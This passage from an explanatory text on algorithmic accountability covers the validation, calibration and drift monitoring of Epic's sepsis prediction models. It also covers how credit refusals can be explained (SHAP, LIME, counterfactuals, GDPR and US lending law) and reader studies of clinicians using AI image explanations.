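The model looked excellent when it could use data from the whole hospital stay, but it was no better than guessing when limited to data from before staff suspected sepsis. An evaluation that included every score would therefore have supported buying it.

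Leakage probably accounts for only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using current orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, because early prediction is harder and less information is available. Patients without sepsis also had longer to reach a high score, since their median stay was 86 hours, while septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The two lower AUCs may therefore be somewhat too low. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the model detected sepsis before the staff did.

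An alert that came after staff first suspected sepsis could still be useful by reminding a busy team to act. In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, an Epic spokesperson said that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and published good results for patients. One before-and-after study found 44 percent lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis once the alert was in use. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and if staff who were more alert to sepsis also recorded milder cases, the death rate would fall even if no more patients survived. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

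### A second version, trained locally

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses boosted trees, an opaque method, and each health system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Three evaluations from 2026 found fairly consistent results for how well it ranks patients when each stay counts once, but less consistent results when every prediction counts.

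| Evaluation | Stays or visits | AUC, highest score per stay | AUC, every prediction | Positive predictive value per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | 31,951 | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 14.5% |

The predictive values are for thresholds that catch about 60 percent of cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated both versions in four health systems, and version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently at Mass General Brigham, storing the scores without showing them to staff. The Tufts results come from the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical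 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested the general version without local training.

Nurses respond to alerts one at a time, so the results for individual predictions are closer to their experience. At Tufts, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUC of 0.62 is probably lower than elsewhere partly because Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Most sepsis there began in the first 12 hours, when scores also ran highest, and averaging by hour keeps that shared timing from raising the AUC. When they muted the alert for eight hours each time it fired, a common remedy for alert fatigue, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm can silence the alert that would have come just before the patient deteriorated.

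The mix of patients also matters. At Mass General Brigham, 68 percent of visits were by people sent home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Similarly, the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

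Version 2 seems to depend less on the staff's suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also report that the AUC dropped little for most orders, though it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

The outcome definition remains a problem. Both studies used Sepsis-3, a research definition whose computable form requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated cannot count as a case. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real patients and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Clinicians may suspect sepsis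 sooner in a survey about it than on a ward. But version 2 gave a median warning of only 1.9 to 10.3 hours before that onset, so some of its early alerts would come after these clinicians wanted to begin treatment.

### Testing the probabilities

Version 2's scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. In their data, no threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50 percent. A doctor who reads the score as a probability will often be badly misled. Testing whether a score can be read as a probability takes several steps, because a model can pass the easier tests and fail the others. An invented model with three stated risks shows how this can happen.

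| Stated risk | Patients | Expected cases | Actual cases | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1,400 | 16.8 | 50 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25% |
| All | 2,000 | 116.8 | 125 | 6.3% |

The model's mean predicted risk of 5.8 percent is close to the actual rate of 6.3 percent only because the model underestimates low risks and overestimates high ones, and these errors almost cancel out.

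Next, fit a line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of stated risk

The calibration intercept is the value of a estimated with b held at 1. Its ideal value is 0. A positive intercept means the predicted risks are too low on average, and a negative one means they are too high. Here it is 0.09, so the average error is again small. The calibration slope is the value of b when a and b are estimated together. Its ideal value is 1. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close to the average, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data. Here the slope is about 0.5.

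A straight line can miss errors at middling risks when the model is accurate at low and high risks, so the analyst also draws a smoothed calibration curve. At each predicted risk, a smoothing method such as loess estimates the actual risk from patients with similar predicted risks, giving the closest ones the most weight. To add a 95 percent interval, the analyst resamples the data many times and redraws the curve each time. She should resample whole patients rather than single scores, because one patient can contribute hundreds of strongly correlated scores. The interval is usually widest at high risks, where there are few patients. With 25 cases among 100 patients, for example, it runs from about 17 to 34 percent.

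The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the gaps to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |observed_b − predicted_b|

where n_b is the number of patients in bin b. In the example:

- 1.2% bin: 0.70 × |0.0357 − 0.012| = 0.0166
- 10% bin: 0.25 × |0.10 − 0.10| = 0
- 50% bin: 0.05 × |0.25 − 0.50| = 0.0125

The total is 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The worst gap adds little because only 5 percent of the patients are in that bin, though they are the ones most likely to trigger an alert. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all 2,000 patients in one bin would reduce it to 0.004, while very small bins can inflate it. With ten patients per bin and a true risk of 10 percent, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

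Dutta and colleagues divided the scores of version 2 by 100 and found an ECE of 0.05 for Sepsis-3, 0.06 for the CDC's definition and 0.07 for the one used in federal quality reporting. Under Sepsis-3, a model that gave everybody a risk of zero would have had a lower ECE, 0.029, because only 2.9 percent of visits involved sepsis. The sepsis rates under the three definitions were 2.9, 2.0 and 1.2 percent, so the three errors are what one would expect if the scores averaged about 8 and overstated risk throughout. If so, Sepsis-3 has the lowest error only because it counts the most patients as septic.

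Formal tests are of limited use. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test squares the gap between actual and expected cases in each bin, divides it by the variance expected from chance, and adds up the results. The total in the example is 91, far above the 7.8 that would be significant at the 5 percent level. The same percentages in only 100 patients would give 4.6, and the model would pass. In a very large sample, a model with a trivial gap would fail. The size of the error and its interval are more useful than a p-value. The relevant sample size is the number of sepsis cases, so at a sepsis rate of 2.9 percent, a hospital needs about 6,900 visits to reach the suggested minimum of 200 cases for a precise curve.

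The last step is to estimate the intercept, slope and curve separately for each subgroup that matters and has enough cases. The evaluations of version 2 mostly compare AUCs between groups, which would not reveal a score that was too high for everyone over 70. The Tufts figures suggest that age should be examined more closely. Among patients without sepsis, the alert flagged 32 percent of those over 69 and less than 1 percent of those under 34. Among flagged patients, 14 percent of the older group and 23 percent of the younger group had sepsis. The same alert may therefore indicate different risks at different ages, but this second comparison is tentative because the younger group had only about 19 true alerts.

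### What recalibration can repair

The simplest repair is to update the intercept, which adds a constant to every patient's log-odds. This needs little data and works well if all the risks are too high or too low by a similar factor, as can happen when only the base rate differs. In the example, it would change the stated risks to 1.3, 10.9 and 52 percent. The total would be right, but the stated risk in the top group would still be about twice the actual risk.

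Platt scaling fits both a and b. It would give about 3.6, 10 and 25 percent, which matches the actual risks because the invented errors lie almost exactly on a line. It also works on raw scores, so a hospital could use it to turn version 2's scores into probabilities.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts patients by score and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring group has the lower observed rate of sepsis. If 12 of 100 patients with scores in the twenties had sepsis and 8 of 100 with scores in the thirties did, it would give both groups 10 percent. It can fit curves that Platt scaling cannot, but it needs more cases and tends to produce arbitrary jumps where there are few patients. Whichever method it chooses, a hospital should fit the correction on data from one period and test it on data from a later one.

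Recalibrating version 1 would have given Michigan's doctors more accurate probabilities but left the AUC close to 0.63, because recalibration does not change the order in which patients are ranked. It also cannot make a late alert earlier, remove the staff's suspicions from the inputs or determine which definition of sepsis is right. A single correction for the whole hospital will not fix errors that run in opposite directions for young and old patients.

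### When patients change, and when the alert changes them

A model that has passed every test can still lose accuracy when the patients, the disease, the treatment or the way staff record data changes. Researchers call this drift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted version 1's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9 percent three weeks before to 21 percent three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43 percent although there were 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

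The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been correct more often than they seemed. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. But even correct alerts can overwhelm staff, and hospitals had planned their response for bacterial sepsis.

A successful alert also changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 30 percent, the alert fires at 25 percent, and early antibiotics prevent 10 of the 30 expected cases. The observed rate is now 20 percent, so the model seems to overestimate risk. If an analyst recalibrates it to 20 percent, the alert will not fire for the next 100 such patients, and 30 of them will develop sepsis. The pneumonia model underestimated the danger of asthma for the same reason, since good care had lowered the observed risk.

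The opposite bias is also possible, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. This can make the alert look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since version 2 was already alerting staff during their study. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after its introduction, which is somewhat reassuring. A silent run before launch avoids both biases. After launch, if its ethics board agreed, a hospital could withhold a random share of alerts and compare the outcomes.

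Wong, Currey and colleagues say there is no standard solution for drift caused by changes in clinicians' behaviour. The routine below is one reasonable design, and its numbers are illustrative. A hospital should choose its own numbers during the silent run, before it has a reason to defend the model, and name someone with the authority to turn off the alerts.

| Check | How often | Trigger | Response |
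|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with an alert, and missing inputs | Weekly | Share reaches 1.5 times its normal level | Review the cause; pause alerts if staff cannot keep up |
| Actual divided by expected cases, intercept and slope | After every 200 cases | Interval for the ratio or slope lies outside 0.8–1.25 | Check for treatment effects, then recalibrate; withdraw if this fails on later patients |
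| False alerts per true alert, counting every alert | Monthly | More than the staff agreed to accept | Raise the threshold; withdraw if too few cases remain detectable |
| Calibration by age, sex and other chosen groups | Yearly | A clear gap in one group | Correct that group's probabilities or stop using the alert for it |
| AUC before the first order suggesting suspicion | Quarterly | Interval includes or lies below 0.5 | Withdraw |

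Based on average figures for the 24 hospitals, the weekly trigger would have fired by the end of the third week after the first COVID-19 case, around the time Michigan paused its alerts. Small hospitals would have to wait much longer for the calibration check. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had a total of 102 cases in five and a half months, so even together they would need most of a year to reach 200 cases.

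Version 1 would have met the condition for withdrawal in Michigan, where the interval for its AUC before the first order was 0.46 to 0.48. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025.

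## Reasons for a refusal based on a credit score

Someone turned away because of a secret credit score can check very little unless the company explains the score. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy.

The firm told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, so the refusal could hardly have been based on that score. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already met its duty, although the firm had told CK nothing more. She went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European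 Union what a proper explanation must contain. The EU court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### What the court required

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must let the person understand the reasons well enough to contest the decision, and the company must provide it even if its calculations are complex.

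An expert in Vienna proposed that the firm disclose CK's data, its formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. He also wanted a year of other people's scores, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice instead held that neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

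The firm had argued that its method was a trade secret. The judgment requires a company that makes this claim to show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. CK might therefore never see the whole formula. Austrian law had denied access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

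The rating firm owed the explanation even though the phone company made the refusal. An earlier case, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, concerned a German agency that calculated credit scores but left the decisions to its customers. The court held in 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the customer relies heavily on it.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment that led to the refusal of CK's contract. The court held that if the two results did differ, the firm had to explain why.

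### Three ways to produce a reason

A company with an opaque model needs a second method to produce its reasons. An invented lender with a simple score can show how the usual methods work, because the right answer is known in advance:

score = 500 + 2 × income − 2 × credit use + 5 × years at address

Income is in thousands a year, and credit use is the percentage of an applicant's credit limit that she has borrowed. The lender requires 500 points. An applicant with an income of 30, credit use of 60 percent and six years at her address gets 470 points, so the lender refuses her.

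Shapley attributions, which the popular SHAP software calculates, divide the gap between her score and the average score of a comparison group, the baseline, among the features. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in the set S have her values and the others have values drawn from the baseline. With p features, feature j's share is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

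where the sum covers every set S that leaves out j. In other words, the method reveals her features one at a time, records how much the average score changes when it reveals feature j, and averages that change over all possible orders.

With a linear score, revealing the applicant's income replaces the average income with hers and changes the score by the same amount, whichever features the method has already revealed. Each feature's share is therefore w_j(x_j − mean_j), where w_j is the feature's weight, x_j is her value and mean_j is the baseline average.

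| | Weight | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Share | Average, people who barely passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | 30 | 38 | −16 | 50 | −40 |
| Credit use | −2 | 60 | 35 | −50 | 50 | −20 |
| Years at address | +5 | 6 | 4 | +10 | 2 | +20 |
| Score | | 470 | 526 | −56 | 510 | −40 |

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the opaque model's behaviour near one applicant:

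1. Make many copies of her record with slightly different values.
2. Run the lender's model f on every copy z.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) that is larger the closer it is to her real record.
4. Find the surrogate g that minimizes Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for using many features.
5. Report the surrogate's coefficients as the reasons.

On the invented score, with no penalty, LIME recovers the true weights of +2, −2 and +5.

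A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The method looks for the record x′ that minimizes

distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 500.

To calculate the distance, one usually divides each change by the feature's typical spread, because a thousand in income and a year at an address are not comparable. Suppose the spreads are 15 thousand for income, 25 percentage points for credit use and 5 years for time at an address. The applicant needs 30 more points on her score. She could get them with 15 thousand more in income (a distance of 1.0), credit use 15 percentage points lower (0.6) or six more years at her address (1.2). The change in credit use has the smallest distance, so the explanation is that the lender would have accepted her if she had used 45 percent of her credit limit instead of 60.

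### When correct reasons disagree

All three methods describe this score correctly, but they give the applicant different reasons. Her main problem is credit use when she is compared with all applicants, but income when she is compared with people who barely passed. LIME's largest coefficient is for years at address, which counts in her favour. The counterfactual changes her credit use, but if the typical spread of credit use were 10 instead of 25, that change would have a distance of 1.5 and the counterfactual would raise her income instead.

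The baseline needs particular attention because applicants never see it. A lender could try several baselines and report the least embarrassing reason they produce, without misstating any number. Naming the comparison group in the notice would at least let applicants see which baseline the lender chose.

LIME has a similar problem with the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose an opaque model adds 40 points if credit use is below 50 percent and none otherwise. For an applicant at 60 percent, copies between 55 and 65 percent would show that credit use makes no difference, while copies between 30 and 90 percent would show that it matters.

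### Attributions as advice

When income has a large negative share, earning more would raise the invented score, but this is not true of every model. For example, a model that uses only income might give 470 points at an income of 30, while applicants average 500. The share for income is then 470 − 500, or −30. It is −30 whether the model's curve rises or falls just above 30, as long as the average stays at 500. If the curve falls, a small raise will lower the applicant's score.

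In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general proof covering every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline average. It is linear if, in any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is often used with neural networks.

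Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise the output, and tries to work it out from the attributions. Here specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer among models where the answer is yes, and sensitivity is the lowest among models where it is no. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. If a way of reading the attributions is right at least 80 percent of the time for every "yes" model, it is right at most about 20 percent of the time for some "no" models. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant and adjusts them elsewhere until their attributions match. This requires a class of models flexible enough to include both, such as neural networks. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose attributions do answer the question.

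To test whether this worst case matters for real models, which may not contain such awkward curves, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. On 20 test cases, they checked whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range gave a higher output than lowering it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the answer little better than random guessing. Simpler local methods, including LIME, could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The tests did not cover boosted trees, for which the results might differ.

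Defenders can also reply that Shapley attributions were meant to explain why an applicant's score is lower than other people's, not to give advice, and that the −30 is correct for that purpose. This seems right, but a lender who sends the number to a refused applicant should expect her to read it as advice.

Correlated features are a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring the group as a whole. A lender could then give "existing debt" as the reason, which would be more stable but vaguer than separate scores for the balance, the limit and the percentage in use.

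Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values to find out how changing an input would affect the output. A lender can do this easily because it owns the model. It can enter incomes of 35, 40 and 45 and report the results, which is close to what the Court of Justice suggested.

### Hidden bias and impossible advice

SHAP and LIME often test a model on artificial records, some of which describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. A dishonest lender could exploit this by building a model that detects such records and scores them by a harmless rule, but scores real applicants by their neighbourhood. The explanation would then show only the harmless rule. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) mentions this kind of manipulation as a reason to doubt explanations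 produced after the fact. It would be harder to fool an auditor who has the model and real applications, and who compares decisions on pairs of realistic records that differ only in neighbourhood.

People often can't act on counterfactual explanations. For example, an applicant may be told that they would have been approved if they had lived at their address for six more years, which they can't quickly change. A lender can restrict the search for counterfactuals to features that people can change, but if the main reason for the refusal was one they can't change, the explanation leaves it out.

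In real life, changing one input can also change another. Suppose the applicant moves to another city for a job that raises her income from 30 to 45. She gains 30 points for income but loses 30 because her years at address drop to zero, so her score is still 470. The counterfactual about income correctly described the model but didn't help her. The lender may also replace the model before she applies again, so a counterfactual doesn't guarantee approval unless the lender agrees to honour it.

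### Taking reasons from the points themselves

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, gave researchers anonymized records of applicants for home-equity credit lines. It challenged them to predict repayment with an opaque model and then explain the model. Rudin, whose argument against opaque models was discussed in the reoffending case, entered with a team that built an interpretable model instead. Their model combines related features into small subscores and adds these up to estimate the risk. The team reported that it was as accurate as neural networks.

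The team took its reasons from the model itself. It also searched for short rules that held for everyone in the data, so if the model rated one applicant as high-risk because of two conditions, it rated everyone else who met both conditions as high-risk too. A LIME surrogate doesn't guarantee this because it describes the model only near one applicant's data.

Even an interpretable score needs a baseline to explain a refusal. The invented score is fully transparent, but the main reason for a refusal still changes with the comparison group. An applicant who has the points can make either comparison herself and work out what any change would do. The same is true of an additive model with curves, because the lender can show her the curve for income. She can then see whether it rises or falls at her income, which she could not learn from a single number.

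### Who gets an interpretable decision

A hybrid model uses a few readable rules for the applicants they cover and sends everyone else to an opaque model. A bank might like this compromise because it can keep most of the accuracy and still give many applicants exact reasons. The other applicants would have to rely on explanations produced after the fact.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues examined which people each part handles. They define a group's interpretability coverage as the share of its members whom the rules handle, and measure disparity as the highest group coverage minus the lowest. If the rules handled 80 percent of applicants over 40 and 35 percent of those under 30, the disparity would be 0.45, even if decisions were equally accurate for both groups.

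The researchers trained about 10,000 models with each of four hybrid methods on data about defendants, incomes and employment, then examined those nearly as accurate as the best. In several settings the disparity approached 1, which means the rules covered nearly all of one group and almost none of another. Disparities were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. On the COMPAS data, one method's rules generally covered Black defendants less often than other defendants.

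Individual treatment was also somewhat arbitrary. If the rules cover a person in a share F of the near-best models, the arbitrariness is

1 − 2 × |F − 1/2|.

The value is 1 for someone covered in half of the models and 0.2 for someone covered in 90 percent of them. When a person's value is near 1, whether they get a readable decision or an opaque one depends largely on which model the developer happened to choose.

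The group disparity was fairly easy to reduce. Capping it at 0.05 during training also lowered it on new data and hardly changed accuracy, but individual arbitrariness stayed about the same. None of the datasets concerned credit, so a lender would have to measure its own disparity, but this requires only a record of which part of the model handled each applicant.

### What American and European law requires

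American law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, but not to describe the procedure behind it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must send an "adverse action" notice. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days and receive them within 30. Under the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender cannot simply state that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

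The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, lets a lender compare an applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. These are the two comparisons in the table above, so a notice with only one reason could name either credit use or income, depending on which comparison the lender uses. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

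The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In 2022, it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In 2023, it warned lenders against relying on the sample reasons in the official forms if those reasons did not match the real ones. According to the wording reproduced by Compliance Alliance, a lender that gives "overly broad, vague" reasons does not comply.

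Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) adds that the agency did not dispute the documents' conclusions. The circulars interpreted the statute and Regulation B, as the copy of the second circular at Justia (2024) shows, and both the statute and the regulation still require specific reasons. A lender with an opaque model still has to give those reasons, but has less official guidance on how to do so.

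A 2026 revision of Regulation B affects what an applicant can do once she knows why she was refused. Its main change is to remove liability for neutral criteria that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* reports that the rule took effect on July 21 and that housing law and state law still allow claims over unintended harm. An applicant for a car loan who learns that her neighbourhood counted against her now has a weaker federal case than an applicant for a mortgage.

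*Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. If a report from an outside company contributed to a refusal, the lender must name that company. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and give them a way to correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

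In Europe, Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the GDPR right. If a decision seriously affects a person and relies on a high-risk AI system, which includes credit scoring, she is entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right also applies when a human makes the final decision, and the company that uses the score must give the explanation.

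The high-risk duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus, an amending law of that year, postponed them to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is separate from those duties, but it covers only systems that the act treats as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then. The GDPR right applies in the meantime.

### What an applicant can do with a reason

An applicant may want to correct a mistake, challenge the decision or improve her chances next time. To correct a mistake, she needs to see the data behind her score. In the invented example, if a clerk recorded her credit use as 60 percent when it was 40, her score should have been 510 and the lender should have accepted her. A notice that says only "credit use too high" might not reveal the error. The Court of Justice treats access to the data as a separate right under Article 15, so a European applicant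 can ask for both the data and the reasons.

To improve her chances, a refused applicant has to predict how the model would respond to a change. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a small model's coefficients helped people make such predictions but did not help them notice the model's mistakes, which someone challenging a decision must do. An applicant reading about her own refusal may pay more attention than those participants did, or may be too upset to study the numbers.

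Even a clear reason may be harder for some people to act on than for others. Jabbar Zare and colleagues cite studies in which some groups needed larger changes than others to reverse a refusal, even though the model was about equally accurate for all groups. A lender can check for this by calculating each group's average counterfactual distance (the size of the change needed to reverse a refusal) among the people it refuses.

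A useful notice to the invented applicant could fit on half a page. In it, the lender would list the three values it used and ask her to report any errors. It would give credit use and income as the main reasons for the refusal and state whom it compared her with. The lender would also tell her that the same model would have accepted her at 45 percent credit use with everything else unchanged, and how long it will honor that result.

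The lender could test the notice on volunteers before sending it to real applicants. It could give them an invented refusal with a wrong value, along with a sheet of correct personal details, and count how many find the error. It could then ask them whether certain changes would reverse the decision and compare their answers with the model's outputs.

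## Clinicians reading images with AI explanations

A doctor who reads a scan with an AI system sees the system's explanation before she decides, unlike a refused borrower, who gets the reasons afterward and can only contest the decision. A good explanation could therefore help the doctor notice a mistake in time. Reader studies test whether explanations do this by having clinicians diagnose from the images alone, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus an explanation.

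Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on head scans from 50 patients. Each participant read every case in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The order was random. Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), an account of the published version, adds that the AI's advice was right in 80 percent of cases.

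### Designing a reader study

The researchers first need a reference diagnosis for each image that is independent of the readers and the AI. For a mole, it usually comes from a biopsy. For a scan, it may be the agreed opinion of specialists who did not see the AI's output.

The order of the conditions matters because people improve with practice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent, 87.7 percent, and 88.5 percent, respectively. Part of the first gain could come from practice or a second look. Randomizing the order and separating the sessions reduce this problem, but readers may still remember a striking scan, and they sometimes change their answer on the same scan for reasons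 unrelated to the AI. Researchers can also randomly assign each clinician to one display, but this requires more clinicians.

A study of AI explanations must include cases where the AI is wrong, since only these can reveal over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its AI advice was always right, so participants could only gain by following it. But if the AI were wrong half the time, clinicians might soon learn to ignore it.

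### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans. For each scan, she records her own answer (bleed or no bleed), sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer.

| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 4 |
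| All | | 50 | 39 | 11 |

The two measures of reliance from the screening example give different results here. Her final answers alone give an over-reliance rate of 70 percent (7 of the 10 scans with wrong advice) and an under-reliance rate of 10 percent (4 of the 40 scans with right advice).

On the scans where her first answer differed from the advice, her over-reliance is 50 percent (3 of 6) and her under-reliance is 40 percent (4 of 10).

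Her rate of over-reliance is higher by either measure, yet she misread four scans through under-reliance and only three through over-reliance, because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong. A similar imbalance may partly explain why Gaube and colleagues found that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. With a less accurate AI, the result could easily be reversed.

The radiologist read 36 scans correctly on her own and 39 with the AI's advice, while the AI alone read 40 correctly. She would have read 46 correctly if she had always known when to follow the AI. An explanation is supposed to move her closer to 46, but it can do so only if it looks different to her when the advice is wrong.

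### Heat maps and the randomization test

Most systems that read images are neural networks, and a common way to explain them is a saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of the image that mattered most to the output. The simplest version uses gradients. If f(x) is the network's score for melanoma on image x, the method calculates ∂f/∂x_i for each pixel i, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel by the size of the result.

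Grad-CAM, a popular variant, produces smoother maps. Inside the network, a late layer produces a set of small grids A_1 to A_K, and each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight α_k and then calculates

map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k).

It enlarges the result to the size of the image, so regions whose patterns raised the score for melanoma light up.

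A heat map can look sensible and still have little to do with the model. Any method that traces the outline of a mole will produce a convincing picture, because a doctor would look at the outline too. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed tests that would expose such a method:

1. Draw the heat map for the trained network.
2. Replace the network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and draw the map again.
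3. Compare the two maps, for example by the rank correlation of their pixels. If they are nearly the same, the map does not depend on what the network learned.
4. As a separate test, train another network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn the real connection between image and diagnosis. Its maps should also look different.

The two-input model f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 illustrates the test. Its gradient with respect to the inputs is (w_1, w_2). If training gave weights of 3 and −1, the gradient emphasizes the first input. Replacing these with random weights of 0.2 and 2 shifts the emphasis to the second. The gradient therefore passes the test, while an outline of the mole would fail because it doesn't depend on the weights.

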